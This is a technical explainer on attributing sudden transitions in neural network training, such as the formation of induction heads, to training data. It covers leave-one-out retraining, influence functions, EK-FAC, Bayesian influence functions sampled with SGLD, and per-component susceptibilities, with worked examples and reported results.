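# Tracing sudden changes in neural network training to the data that drives them

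## Sudden changes during training and what it means to trace them to data

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Most of this process is gradual, but sometimes a network's inner workings reorganise within a comparatively short stretch of training and it gains a new ability. This change is called a transition. Researchers have described several transitions in detail, and some now ask which training examples drive them and when in training those examples matter. The main tools for this are older than deep learning. Statisticians in the 1970s used influence functions to find the data points that most affect a fitted regression, and susceptibilities come from physics, where they measure how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance.

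Many of the experiments use language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token before seeing it. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.11 for nine tenths, and zero for one. The total loss is the average over a large body of text.

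Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a small batch of text, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. A run repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that they can later test the model as it was at step 5,000, for example.

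Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for every position in the text and updates those lists layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head divides one unit of attention among the current and earlier positions, then adds information from them to the current position in proportion to their shares. A head "attends" to a token when that token's position receives a large share.

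### How a model comes to continue a repeated phrase

In the best-studied transition, a transformer learns to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, attributed this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. In the paper's example, the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The likely next word is "sat", which the model predicts as follows.

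1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends at every position to the position just before it and copies across what it finds. The position that holds "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the information about predecessors at all the earlier positions. The match is at "sat", so the head attends to "sat". It does not attend to the first "cat".
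3. The later head raises the probability of the token it attends to, and "sat" becomes the favoured continuation.

After "sat", the same steps give "on", then "the", and so on to the end of the phrase. The later head is called an induction head, and it forms the induction circuit together with the earlier heads it depends on. An induction pattern is a token pair that has occurred earlier in the text, such as the second "cat sat". The circuit works for any pair of tokens, unlike a memorised table of common phrases.

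It also needs two layers, because a single ordinary head cannot use a token's predecessor when it assigns attention. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could mix in information from the preceding position. With this change, one-layer models began to gain much from earlier context, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models began to do so sooner than usual.

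To find induction heads, the researchers gave each head a prefix-matching score. They drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated the sequence four times after a start-of-text marker, and ran it through the model. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives, from each token, to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it. A head that always attends there scores close to one. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases from the training data, so a high score is good evidence that it follows the general rule. A full induction head must also pass a separate test for copying, since a head might attend to the right token without copying it.

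Olsson and colleagues tracked these scores through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. Induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (somewhat earlier in the small models). During the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The total loss showed a small bump. None of this happened in the ordinary one-layer models.

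Researchers called the episode a phase change, and it became the standard example of a transition because its mechanism is known in small models, testing for it takes little compute, and it appears in models small enough to train repeatedly. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the benefit of long contexts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the weights of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. They found that just three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head.

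In 2022, it was less certain how much induction heads explain in large models. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that some broader development, such as learning to chain layers together, might have produced both the heads and the better use of context. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supplied part of the missing test by removing the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest scores from widely used large models. It concluded that these heads are essential when a model has to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

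### Changes that the total loss hides

Olsson and colleagues could see their transition in the loss curve, which they considered unusual. The total loss is an average over every kind of token, so a change on one kind affects it only in proportion to how common that kind is. If one token in fifty belongs to the affected kind and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by one nat, the total falls by 0.02 nats. A drop that small is very hard to pick out when it is spread over a few thousand steps in which everything else is improving too. The induction circuit left a visible bump because repetition is common in ordinary text.

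Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes without relying on the loss. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights and estimated its local learning coefficient (LLC) at successive checkpoints. The LLC measures a solution's complexity by how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance for loss gets stricter. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, and only afterwards examined what the model had acquired in each stage.

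| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position in the text |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; the model makes better use of context |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |

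So the two halves of the induction circuit appeared one after the other. The loss curve does not clearly show the boundaries between these stages. In a second, much smaller transformer trained on regression problems, two of the boundaries were clear in the loss, so the method can find boundaries whether or not they are clear in the loss. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs of the language model, each with different starting weights and a different order of training batches.

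These changes are abrupt only in a relative sense. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later form the circuit had begun to read from and write to shared parts of the model's internal state during LM2, before any measurable change in attention or output. The stage boundaries also depend on how the curve is smoothed and how flat it must be to count as level. Hoogland and colleagues showed that stages and structures coincide, but left it to later work to establish that one causes the other.

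Other researchers have found hidden transitions by splitting up the loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examined a variant of the language model BERT and found clear transitions in its performance on phrases, while its loss on ordinary validation text declined smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped samples by how their losses changed during training and found clusters that improved suddenly. It argues that such breakthroughs are frequent throughout training. If that is right, a transition changes the loss strongly on some samples and barely on most, and this difference is a natural starting point for asking where the transition comes from.

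### Why trace structure back to data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for tracing these changes to data. Two networks can do equally well on the same training set but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on new inputs. For example, a model with a large table of memorised phrases might score as well on familiar text as a model with induction heads, but only the model with induction heads could continue a repeated string of random tokens.

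The paper connects this to alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what a human wants. It argues that most alignment techniques amount to changing the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples, or use human preferences to steer it, and hope that the right behaviour follows. They control only the data, which shapes the model's internal structure, which in turn shapes how the model generalises. They would need to understand both of these effects before they could be confident of the result.

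This position paper acknowledges the objections that such understanding may be unnecessary for alignment or out of reach. Its argument gives a reason to look for the connection between data and structure, but experiments are needed to show whether anyone can find it in a particular model.

### Removing a sample and training again

Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how training samples affect a model's behaviour or internal structure. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining: train a model on all the data, train it again without one sample, and compare. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, write the comparison for a removed sample $i$ and some other sample $j$, at training time $t$, as

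$$\Delta \ell_{j,t} = \ell_{j,t}(\text{all data}) - \ell_{j,t}(\text{all data except } i).$$

If the loss on sample $j$ is 0.40 with sample $i$ in the training set and 0.55 without it, the difference is −0.15, so sample $i$ helped. A positive difference would mean that sample $i$ did harm. To study structure, a researcher can replace the loss with the induction score or another measure of an internal component.

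The subscript $t$ is unusual because many attribution methods give a sample one score for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues argue that networks learn in stages, so a sample may help at one stage and hinder at the next, and a single score can miss both effects. They therefore track the difference throughout training, and in some experiments they withhold a sample only for a short window.

Leave-one-out retraining is easy to interpret but mostly impractical. It takes a new training run for every sample, which is feasible for a data set of eight items but not for one of a billion. It can also miss the influence of repeated content. If a thousand documents contain much the same passage, removing one leaves 999, and the comparison will show almost no effect even if the passage matters a great deal. Two runs on identical data also differ somewhat if they start from different random weights,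 and that difference can hide the effect of one document. Influence functions and related methods were developed largely to avoid retraining. They estimate from a single model what a small change in a sample's weight would do.

### Three claims about data and a transition

Suppose an attribution method picks out a few hundred passages just as the induction circuit forms. The claim that these passages caused the circuit could mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

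The weakest claim is that the passages mark the transition, meaning that the models before and after it differ most on them. Two checkpoints and a list of losses are enough to show this. Olsson and colleagues compared checkpoints this way on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. After the transition, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase the text had already used, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". Lee and colleagues derive a link between such differences and influence. They show that influence should spike for the samples on which the two states of the model differ most, and say that these peaks pick out the samples that "characterize" the transition.

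Data that marks a transition doesn't necessarily cause it. The token "Potter" marks this one well, but the new circuit makes the model worse at predicting "Potter", so a training step on that token would, if anything, push against the circuit. The random sequences used to compute the induction score are an even clearer example. They show the circuit forming about as sharply as any text could, but they were made up as test material, so they didn't cause it to form.

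To test the stronger claim that changing certain samples speeds up or delays the transition, researchers have to alter the data, train again and see when the induction score rises. Comparing checkpoints can't establish this. The experiment needs several runs, since the timing varies by chance, and a control in which the researchers alter an equal number of other samples. If the claim is about when the samples matter, they also have to try the same alteration at other points in training. In an experiment of this kind, Lee and colleagues report that extra weight on induction patterns sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when it was added as the circuit began to form than when it was added earlier.

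Even with controls, a shift in timing can be hard to interpret. Muşat and colleagues found that, in their simplified setting, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length of the texts roughly quadruples the wait. An edit that also shortens the texts might therefore bring the transition forward regardless of what they contain.

The strongest claim is that the transition would not happen without particular samples. To support it, researchers would have to remove those samples and train well past the point where the transition usually occurs, because a delayed transition looks the same as an absent one if training stops too soon. They would also have to show that other samples of the same kind cannot take their place.

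Existing evidence weighs against any such dependence for the induction circuit, but less decisively than it first appears. The circuit forms at a similar point in models of many sizes, but this is weak evidence because the models that Olsson and colleagues trained on a given data set all saw the same examples in the same order. One unusual batch could have set off the change in all of them. Their small models also went through the transition on a second data set, made up only of internet books, but the first data set included internet books too, so the two may overlap. The five runs by Hoogland and colleagues, each with the batches in a different order, make it unlikely that the order of the data is responsible, but they do not rule out a crucial set of documents that appeared at some point in every run.

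The circuit may still need a particular kind of data to form. Tom Lieberum, who looked for induction heads in publicly available models and commented on the work of Olsson and colleagues, suggested that their formation depends on the data distribution, specifically on how useful induction is for the text. On text without repetition, the circuit would not reduce the loss. A transition can therefore depend on a kind of data without depending on any one sample of it. Leave-one-out retraining is poorly suited to detecting this dependence because it removes only one sample at a time.

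## How influence and susceptibility are defined and measured

Influence functions are based on a much smaller change than leave-one-out retraining is. They give every training sample an importance, normally 1, and estimate how fast an observable would change if one sample's importance rose slightly. An observable is any quantity that one can compute from the model's weights.

### The classical influence function

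Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network, $\ell_i(w)$ for its loss on sample $i$, and $\beta_i$ for that sample's importance. Training looks for the weights $w^*$ that minimise the total loss $\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(w)$. At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each weight, is zero:

$$\sum_k \beta_k \nabla \ell_k(w^*) = 0.$$

If $\beta_i$ rises a little, the minimum moves, and the same condition has to hold in the new place. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\beta_i$ gives

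$$\nabla \ell_i(w^*) + H\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial \beta_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial \beta_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule then turns the movement of the weights into a change in the observable $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

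The factors are easiest to follow from right to left. The negative gradient of the sample's loss is the direction in which the sample pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the total loss is nearly flat and small in directions where it curves steeply. The gradient of the observable converts the change in the weights into a change in the observable.

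For example, a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ on each number $x$, trained on 1, 2 and 6, settles at their average, 3. Each sample contributes a curvature of 1, so the Hessian is 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3-6=-3$, so the weight moves by $-\tfrac13\times(-3)=1$ for each unit of importance added to the 6. The gradient of the loss on a test number 5 is $3-5=-2$, so the influence of the 6 on the 5 is $-2\times1=-2$. As with leave-one-out retraining, a negative value means that the sample helps.

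Actually removing the 6 would lower the average from 3 to 1.5, but the formula predicts a drop of only 1. The formula is exact only for very small changes in importance, and removing one of three samples is a large change. In a data set of many thousands, the gap would usually be much smaller.

### What goes wrong partway through training

The derivation requires a minimum and an invertible Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the Hessian of a neural network is generally not invertible. A network in the middle of a transition also has not reached a minimum.

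A network with two weights shows both problems. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its one training example has input 1 and target output 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and one half, fits perfectly. At $a=b=1$, the loss has no curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Inverting the Hessian there would require dividing by zero, so the matrix is called singular. Large networks have many such flat directions.

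At $a=b=0.5$, partway through training, gradient descent is still raising both weights, so the condition at the start of the derivation is false. The curvature in the direction in which both weights grow together is −0.25. With these values, the formula gives +1.125 for the influence of the sample on its own loss, implying that more training on the sample would raise that loss. In fact, a small training step on the sample lowers it.

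### Damping and EK-FAC

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H+\gamma I$. This is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the current weights. In the two-weight network, $\gamma=1$ turns the curvature of −0.25 into 0.75, and the influence becomes −0.375, which has the right sign. With $\gamma=0.3$, however, the influence is about −5.6, so its size depends on the choice of $\gamma$.

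Damped influence can still be useful before training converges. In a small linear network, Lee and colleagues tried damping constants from 0.001 to 10 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (its greatest curvature in any direction). They report that damped influence also showed the rises, falls and sign changes they had found by retraining. They also tried the Gauss-Newton version of the Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near the checkpoint. For the usual losses, this version has no negative curvature, but it still has flat directions and needs damping.

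For large networks, the matrix is also too big. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the problem manageable in several steps:

1. It replaces the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix, which for language models is the same as the Gauss-Newton version. The computer estimates this matrix by running the model on training data and sampling from its predictions.
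2. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.
3. It approximates each block by a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two factors have a million each.
4. It corrects the eigenvalues of the result, which are the curvatures along its main directions, and then inverts it.

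Steps 1 to 4, the fitting phase, take a lot of computation, but one fit per checkpoint is enough for any number of influence scores there. The approximations in steps 2 and 3 cause errors that do not disappear with more data. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers, so according to Kreer and colleagues it leaves out influence through attention and normalisation layers. A newer method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC and refines the answer by iteration, which takes hundreds of further updates per query.

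### From one set of weights to a distribution

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids the Hessian by replacing the single solution $w^*$ with a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours those fitting the data:

$$p_\beta(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(w)}\,\pi(w).$$

The prior $\pi(w)$ describes which weights are favored before any data is seen, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When the loss is a negative log probability, as it is for language models, this is Bayes' rule with an adjustable importance for each sample.

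The BIF is the rate at which the posterior average of an observable changes with $\beta_i$. That average is a fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi(w)\, e^{-\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}.$$

Differentiating the exponential with respect to $\beta_i$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_i(w)$. By the quotient rule, the numerator contributes $-\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]$ and the denominator contributes $+\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. Together they are minus a covariance:

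$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi) = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi).$$

When sample $i$ counts for more, the posterior shifts towards weights with lower loss on it. If those weights also tend to have lower loss on sample $j$, the average loss on $j$ falls.

To estimate the covariance, one draws several sets of weights from the posterior and writes down both losses for each. With four draws:

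| Draw | Loss on sample $i$ | Loss on sample $j$ | Product of deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.2 × −0.3 = 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The means are 1.0 and 2.0. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 0.12, and dividing by three (one less than the number of draws) gives a sample covariance of 0.04. The BIF is therefore −0.04, which means sample $i$ helps with sample $j$. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of draws.

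The covariance is symmetric, so the influence of $i$ on $j$ always equals the influence of $j$ on $i$. The classical formula is also symmetric when the observable is a loss. Training itself is not symmetric, because a document can't affect the model before training reaches that document.

In well-behaved models, the BIF and the classical formula nearly agree. For the model that learns an average, with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance one third. The BIF of the 6 on the 5 is about −2.06, while the classical formula gives −2. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula ignores. Kreer and colleagues show that, if the Hessian has an inverse, the classical term dominates in large data sets because the Hessian grows with the number of samples.

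For a real network, a computer cannot explore the posterior over all possible weights, and researchers usually want to know about one particular checkpoint anyway. They therefore use a localised posterior, whose prior is a bell curve centred on the checkpoint $w^*$:

$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k \ell_k(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The last term is the penalty that damping adds in the classical formula. At a minimum of the loss, the leading term of the local BIF equals the damped influence function with the same $\gamma$.

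Unlike the classical formula, the local BIF doesn't need the checkpoint to be a minimum, which is the main reason for using it to study transitions. But it may not capture what happens in training, because it describes how a distribution of weights around the checkpoint would shift, while training moves a single set of weights along a path. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict the results of retraining if training by stochastic gradient methods approximates Bayesian inference, a hypothesis with some support but no general proof.

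### Drawing weights with SGLD

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise and a pull towards the checkpoint. One step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon,$$

where $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ training samples and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The plain $\beta$ here is a single inverse temperature, separate from the importances $\beta_i$. In practice researchers tune the product $n\beta$ as one number, which sets how strongly the data count against the noise. The procedure for a checkpoint is as follows.

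1. Start a copy of the model at the checkpoint.
2. Run it on all the samples of interest and record their losses and any other observables.
3. Take one SGLD step. The batch gradient moves the weights downhill, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in a random direction.
4. Repeat the recording and the step until the chain is long enough, sometimes discarding an initial burn-in period.
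5. Run several such chains from the same checkpoint, put their records together, and compute the covariances.

Without the noise, the weights would settle at one point and the losses would hardly vary together. The pull keeps the draws close by. With $\gamma=300$, the localised posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.06 for each weight in a direction where the loss is flat. Kreer and colleagues studied a model with 2.8 billion weights by running five chains of 1,000 draws each, with a burn-in of 100 steps.

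Many of the experiments use RMSProp-SGLD, a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. Kreer and colleagues found that variants of this kind give better results over a wider range of settings. Lee and colleagues tested this on linear networks, where the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) is known from theory, and found that RMSProp-SGLD estimated it better than plain SGLD.

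Researchers can also let only some weights vary. In their main language experiments, Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, and the same method can restrict influence to the weights of a single head.

### Normalised and per-token influence

A raw covariance can be large because two losses move together closely or because one of them varies a lot, so a few volatile samples can dominate every comparison. The normalised BIF divides by the standard deviations of both losses, which turns the covariance into a correlation between −1 and 1. In the example with four draws, the two losses rise and fall in exact proportion, so their correlation is 1 and the normalised BIF is −1, even though the raw value is only −0.04. Some published charts show the correlation itself, so a positive value in them means that the samples help each other.

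In a language model, the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, all of which the model computes in a single pass. Researchers who save these token losses separately at each draw can calculate the BIF between any token in one text and any token in another without further passes. The raw influence between two texts is the sum over all such pairs.

Kreer and colleagues did this with the largest model they used from Pythia, a family of openly released language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals", had strongly correlated losses. EK-FAC software normally computes the effect of one training token on an entire query text. Computing the effect on each query token separately would take one scoring pass per query token, which soon becomes impractical.

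### How a sample can have influence before the model has seen it

At an early checkpoint, the optimiser has not yet reached most of the training data. Lee and colleagues define the influence of these later samples by changing the baseline. The BIF is a derivative that measures the effect of slightly increasing a sample's importance, starting from one if the model has already trained on it and from zero if it has not. For a sample still to come, this means adding it to the data with a very small weight.

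The calculation hardly changes, because SGLD takes its gradient batches from one source and records losses on another. The recorded samples don't have to be in the training set. For example, one can measure the influence of sequences of random tokens while the gradients come from ordinary text.

The BIF therefore measures how a sample's loss and the observable vary together among nearby weights, not how the sample affected the run. A strongly negative BIF at step 128 means only that the two tend to rise and fall together. A document from late in training can have such a value even though it can't have helped build the model at that step. Methods such as TracIn and SOURCE instead follow the actual updates and add up a sample's effects along the training path.

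### The susceptibility of a component

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the same mathematics to parts of a model. They begin with a shift in the data distribution. If $q$ is the ordinary distribution of text and $q'$ is another, such as computer code, then the mixture $(1-h)q+hq'$ contains a share $h$ of code. The susceptibility of an observable is the rate at which its posterior average changes as $h$ rises from zero, divided by $n\beta$. Differentiating as before gives

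$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\;L'-L),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on ordinary text and $L'$ is the average loss on the other distribution.

For one component $C$, usually an attention head, the observable $\phi_C$ is the rise in the ordinary loss, $L(w)-L(w^*)$, when only the component's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. The average of $\phi_C$ shows how tightly the trained solution constrains the component, and it is closely related to an LLC for that component alone. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes this average as the "slack" in a head, meaning how far its weights can vary before the loss rises.

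The per-token susceptibility is the response to a shift towards a single token $y$ in a single context $x$:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

A component's susceptibility to a shift towards a body of code is the average of its per-token susceptibility over all the tokens in that code. The BIF and the per-token susceptibility differ as follows.

| | BIF between two samples | Per-token susceptibility |
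|---|---|---|
| What responds | Loss on another sample | Rise in the average loss when only one component varies |
| Change to the data | One sample counts more and the others count as before | One token in context takes a larger share and all others a smaller one |
| Formula | $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$ | $-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ell_{xy}-L)$ |

Expanding the second formula makes the relation exact:

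$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ell_{xy}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,L).$$

The first term is the BIF of the token on the observable $\phi_C$. The second term is the same for every token, and it can give the susceptibility the opposite sign from the BIF. Suppose that over four draws of a head's weights, the average loss deviates from its mean by 0, 0.04, −0.04 and 0. The loss on a certain token moves in the same direction but only half as far, deviating by 0, 0.02, −0.02 and 0. The BIF of the token on $\phi_C$ is then about −0.0005 and the second term is about +0.0011, so the susceptibility is about +0.0005.

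Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all tokens, which removes the second term. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make this token less likely, more so than for a typical token. They take a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

The estimates differ from the formula only in using two sets of draws. The averages of the product and of $\phi_C$ come from draws in which only the component varies, while the average of $\ell_{xy}-L$ comes from draws in which all weights vary. The result is an ordinary covariance plus a term that depends on how the token's relative loss differs between the two sets of draws. This extra term varies between tokens.

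Every component also needs its own sampling run. For four small transformers with about 3 million weights each, the per-token calculation at one checkpoint used 16 high-end graphics processors (NVIDIA A100s) for 50 hours each. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all 384 heads at a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

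The terms "influence" and "susceptibility" overlap in the literature. A BIF is also a susceptibility in the broad sense used in physics, which is why Lee and colleagues expect it to peak at transitions.

### How well the BIF predicts retraining, and at what cost

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC by retraining models on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the influence scores of its samples to predict the losses on a set of test samples. They then ranked the predicted losses and the retrained model's actual losses separately, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation is the linear datamodelling score, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

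The BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well on images. The model was a ResNet-9 with 1,972,792 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. The researchers retrained it 100 times, tested it on 10,000 images, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The BIF scored slightly higher on small data sets and EK-FAC slightly higher on large ones, where the gap was within the margin of error. Both did better than two simpler methods, TRAK and gradient similarity. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients together.

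However, the scores varied a lot from one seed to another, and the scores of the different methods rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions in general do not fully capture the effect of removing samples.

The BIF did worse on language. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the version with 14 million weights, 100 times on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, each 1,024 tokens long. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the BIF 0.110, with standard deviations between 0.109 and 0.125. The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and lower than gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. Its 0.110 was the best value from a wide search over sampler settings. The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art results in predicting retraining, but this holds only for the image experiments.

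This weakness matters for the study of transitions because much of the evidence from language models relies on the BIF. The test does not settle whether the BIF is reliable in those studies, because it used whole passages and a short fine-tuning run, while they mostly average over many tokens of one kind. Such averages may be more reliable than scores for single passages, but this would have to be tested separately by retraining.

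The computing resources each method needs depend on the size of the model and the number of queries. On the small image model, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of graphics memory. There, Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 queries with 2,000 draws, which took 836,000 passes of a single sequence through the model. EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices on a million text samples, and it stored 41 GiB of results for the largest model. This experiment compared only computing resources, because retraining models of that size would have taken too much computation.

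EK-FAC therefore suits a researcher with one finished model and thousands of queries, since the fit is computed once and reused for every query. Lee and colleagues had few samples and many checkpoints, and they chose the BIF partly because EK-FAC would have needed a new fit at each checkpoint.

### How far the sampler settings matter

For images, Kreer and colleagues varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the scores changed little as long as the losses along the chain settled down, but some combinations of these values made the sampler diverge. In the language test, the score depended heavily on the settings, and Kreer and colleagues name this sensitivity as the main obstacle to closing the gap with EK-FAC.

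$\gamma$ and $\beta$ are part of the definition of the localised posterior. Longer chains can remove random error from an estimate, but changing $\gamma$ changes the quantity being estimated, and may even change the sign of an influence. For a picture of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because pictures of oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another, and the sampler settings may determine which effect appears. They did not test this explanation.

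In their linear network, Lee and colleagues compared the BIF over the course of training with leave-one-out retraining at different settings. The agreement changed smoothly with the settings and was best with a strong pull and small steps. Their main chart uses the settings that agreed best, so it shows how well the BIF can perform when retraining is available to guide the choice of settings, which it usually isn't for a large model. For Pythia-14M, they tried two values of $n\beta$ (256 and 1,024) and two of $\gamma$ (500 and 1,000), and the overall course of influence through training did not vary substantially. Kreer and colleagues explored a much wider range for images.

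Susceptibility estimates also depend on the SGLD settings, and Baker and colleagues describe this effect as poorly understood. They add that successive draws in a chain resemble one another, so 200 draws contain less information than 200 independent ones. Running several chains only partly makes up for this.

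## Why influence should peak when a model switches solutions

Lee and colleagues expect influence to peak during a transition because of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Sumio Watanabe developed it for singular models, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. As data accumulate, the posterior of a model without this redundancy narrows steadily around one solution, but the posterior of a singular model can stay on a simple, inaccurate solution for a while and then move quickly to a more complex, more accurate one. Lee and colleagues use this switch as an idealised model of a transition.

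### Free energy

The posterior probability of a region of weights $U$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $L$ is the average loss on them. The free energy of the region is $F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)$, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. A difference of 1 in free energy means odds of about 2.7 to 1. For large $n$, Watanabe's free energy formula gives

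$$F_n(U)\approx nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n,$$

where $w^*$ is the best point in the region and $\lambda$ is its LLC.

The first term is the total loss at the best point. The second comes from the volume of weights that fit almost as well. With $n$ samples, weights contribute much to the integral only if their average loss is within roughly $1/n$ of the best. The volume of weights within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so at $\varepsilon=1/n$ it is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is about $\lambda\log n$.

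In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, the perfect fits form a curve. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ leaves a strip around this curve of width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the best fit were a single point at the bottom of a bowl, the tolerance would leave an ellipse of area proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the LLC would be 1. An isolated bowl-shaped minimum in a model with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$, and flat directions lower it (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

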